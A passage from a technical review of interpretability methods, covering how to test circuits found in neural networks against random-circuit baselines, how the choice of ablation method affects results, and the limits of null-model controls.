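| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues found that the two circuits were not minimal. They could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the circuit for names, with little effect on faithfulness.

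Two further tests compare the circuit with 100 others built from random paths between the embeddings and the output. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of these random circuits. The circuits for names and years passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the full model's connections. The docstring and induction circuits passed when the random circuits contained 30% of them. All four are therefore far better than random circuits, although none matches the full model.

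The partial necessity test checks whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing random connections. All four circuits passed when the random connections came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself.

One result casts doubt on such comparisons. For names and years, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

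The strict tests also have weaknesses. The equivalence test uses only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt, so a circuit fails if it is very slightly worse on every prompt but passes if it makes large errors in both directions equally often. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported this for their comparison of circuits for rare and common words. Depending on the model, their test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, and it could easily miss smaller ones.

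Shi and colleagues made every comparison within a single model, and their random circuits did not come from a search, so their tests cannot show whether searching created the behaviour. A nonsense circuit with over 95% accuracy would probably beat nearly all random circuits on its nonsense task.

### Controls on the ablation itself

A good null model does not correct a misleading ablation, because the same flaw can affect the trained and random networks differently.

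When a circuit search replaces many parts of a network with resampled values, researchers must choose whether to take those values from one other input or from several. Using one input keeps the values consistent with one another, whereas mixing inputs can create a combination that the network never produces.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation avoids this choice because every replacement is a fitted constant. They prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average of the damage that its possible values would do, and none of those values can do less damage than the best constant.

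Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's values with those from a matched prompt that changes only the relevant detail. Researchers trust this method, but it requires a specially designed prompt for every task. On the name task, optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

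The choice of ablation method also changes how accurate known circuits appear. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson found circuits for the name task that were smaller than the hand-made one and had 84% to 85% less error. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. They take this as evidence that the hand-made circuit includes most of the important parts, and that spoofing exaggerated its errors. The fitted constants may instead compensate for whatever a circuit lacks, which would make all circuits look more alike. Either way, the constants are part of the search, so researchers should refit them for each null model.

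Freezing the normalization removes the advantage that rescaling gives small circuits. Ablating a single component with and without freezing shows how much of the apparent self-repair comes from rescaling.

**Random subsets of the removed parts.** A circuit that the model really uses should still work when some of the parts outside it remain active. To check this, each test ablates a random half of the outside parts. If the circuit fails whenever one particular outside part is active, each test has a 50% chance of exposing the problem, and ten tests would miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the circuit fails only when two particular parts are both active, ten tests would miss it about 6% of the time, so failures that depend on more parts require more tests.

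**Importance in the full model.** The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* ranked nodes by how much damage removing them did to the full model, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit examined did poorly. This may be less serious than it sounds, because many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations in their normal range. The replication notes that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits than the zero ablation it used, but with about 100 more nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name.

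*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size and with one that keeps the components with the largest weights. The software reports how many standard deviations the circuit's score is above the random circuits' average. That number can be very large when the random circuits all have similar scores, so it does not replace the raw difference in scores.

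**Inputs outside the search.** New prompts should differ from the search prompts in ways that could expose a wrong rule. Seth and colleagues include paraphrases, irrelevant extra sentences and a version of the name task that spans two sentences. Holding out a random subset of the original prompts is a much weaker test. It would not have exposed the wrong rule in the sparse pronoun circuits, because every original prompt named one man and one woman.

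Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, test sensitivity to the search prompts themselves. They delete a random part of the prompt set, run the search, and repeat this many times. A component stays in the circuit only if more than a share τ of the runs select it. If each run deletes an example with probability d, the decision is guaranteed, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, to survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions, where r is

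log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down.

With d = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. The guarantee also applies to components that the procedure confidently excludes. The procedure leaves the remaining components undecided.

In an image classifier, the certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that responded to teeth and dropped some that responded to a bird. Certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, and in GPT-2 they used up to 80% fewer connections with no loss of accuracy. The procedure removes parts of a circuit that appear only because of the particular prompts chosen, but it does not test whether training created the structure. Searches of a reset network could also agree, for instance because they all find the same useful embeddings.

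### Matching the control to the inference

The four inferences that structure without training can undermine require different controls:

| Inference | What can mislead | Control | What a pass would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the part carries was learned | Random layers preserve information from the input and the embeddings | Refit the probe or autoencoder on networks with random blocks and a matched weight scale | Training made the information easier to read than random layers would |
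| A circuit found by search was already at work in the model | The choice of what to remove creates the behaviour | Rerun the search on reset networks and nonsense tasks, then test the circuit with random subsets of the other parts active and on prompts where rival rules disagree | The model contains structure specific to this task, and the circuit works alongside the rest of the network |
| The size of the damage measures the part's function | Inserted values, rescaling, and large outputs do damage by themselves | Use optimal or resampled values, freeze the normalization, and ablate other parts with outputs of similar size | The damage comes from losing information about the input, and is greater than for comparable parts |
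| A part that can be randomized without harm does nothing | A random layer may be good enough, or other parts may compensate | Compare fresh weights with zero and mean ablation, then repeat with likely backups removed | The network can do this task without the part, and the known backups do not explain why |

Not every claim needs all of these controls. A plain ablation result involves none of the four inferences, but repeating the ablation with another replacement value is still useful.

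### What the controls cannot settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is an easy test to pass. Almost anything a network learns can make its activations differ from random ones. For example, if positive and negative reviews differed in how often they used rare words, a sentiment probe might beat every null model because training made the activations better at separating common words from rare ones. The probe's advantage would be real, but it would not show that the model represents sentiment.

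A null model can also score badly for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. Its token representations may be nearly identical in late layers, its attention may be too uniform, or the search settings may not suit it. One remedy is to use several null models with different defects. Another is to include a positive control, a network known to contain the mechanism. The small two-rule transformers of Bayat Makou and colleagues served this purpose. An analysis's result on an ordinary network is much easier to trust if the analysis finds nothing in the null models and reliably finds a mechanism that researchers planted.

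A failure to beat the random-network baseline also needs careful interpretation, because the analysis may have had too little data, or the random network may succeed for a legitimate reason, as critics of the saliency tests pointed out.

Comparison with random networks also cannot show which of two explanations is right when both depend on training. The right and wrong rules in the sparse models' pronoun circuits both rely on learned information about names, so both should beat a reset network by a similar margin. More null models would have made p smaller for both rules without helping to distinguish them.

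To choose between learned explanations, researchers need new inputs or interventions on which the explanations predict different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if at least one candidate explanation fits perfectly, adding such tests never increases the number that do. If several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this situation in subject–verb agreement as well as in copying. In their smaller study of agreement, the circuits for rare and common words again had different connections but largely worked on each other's prompts in all five models.
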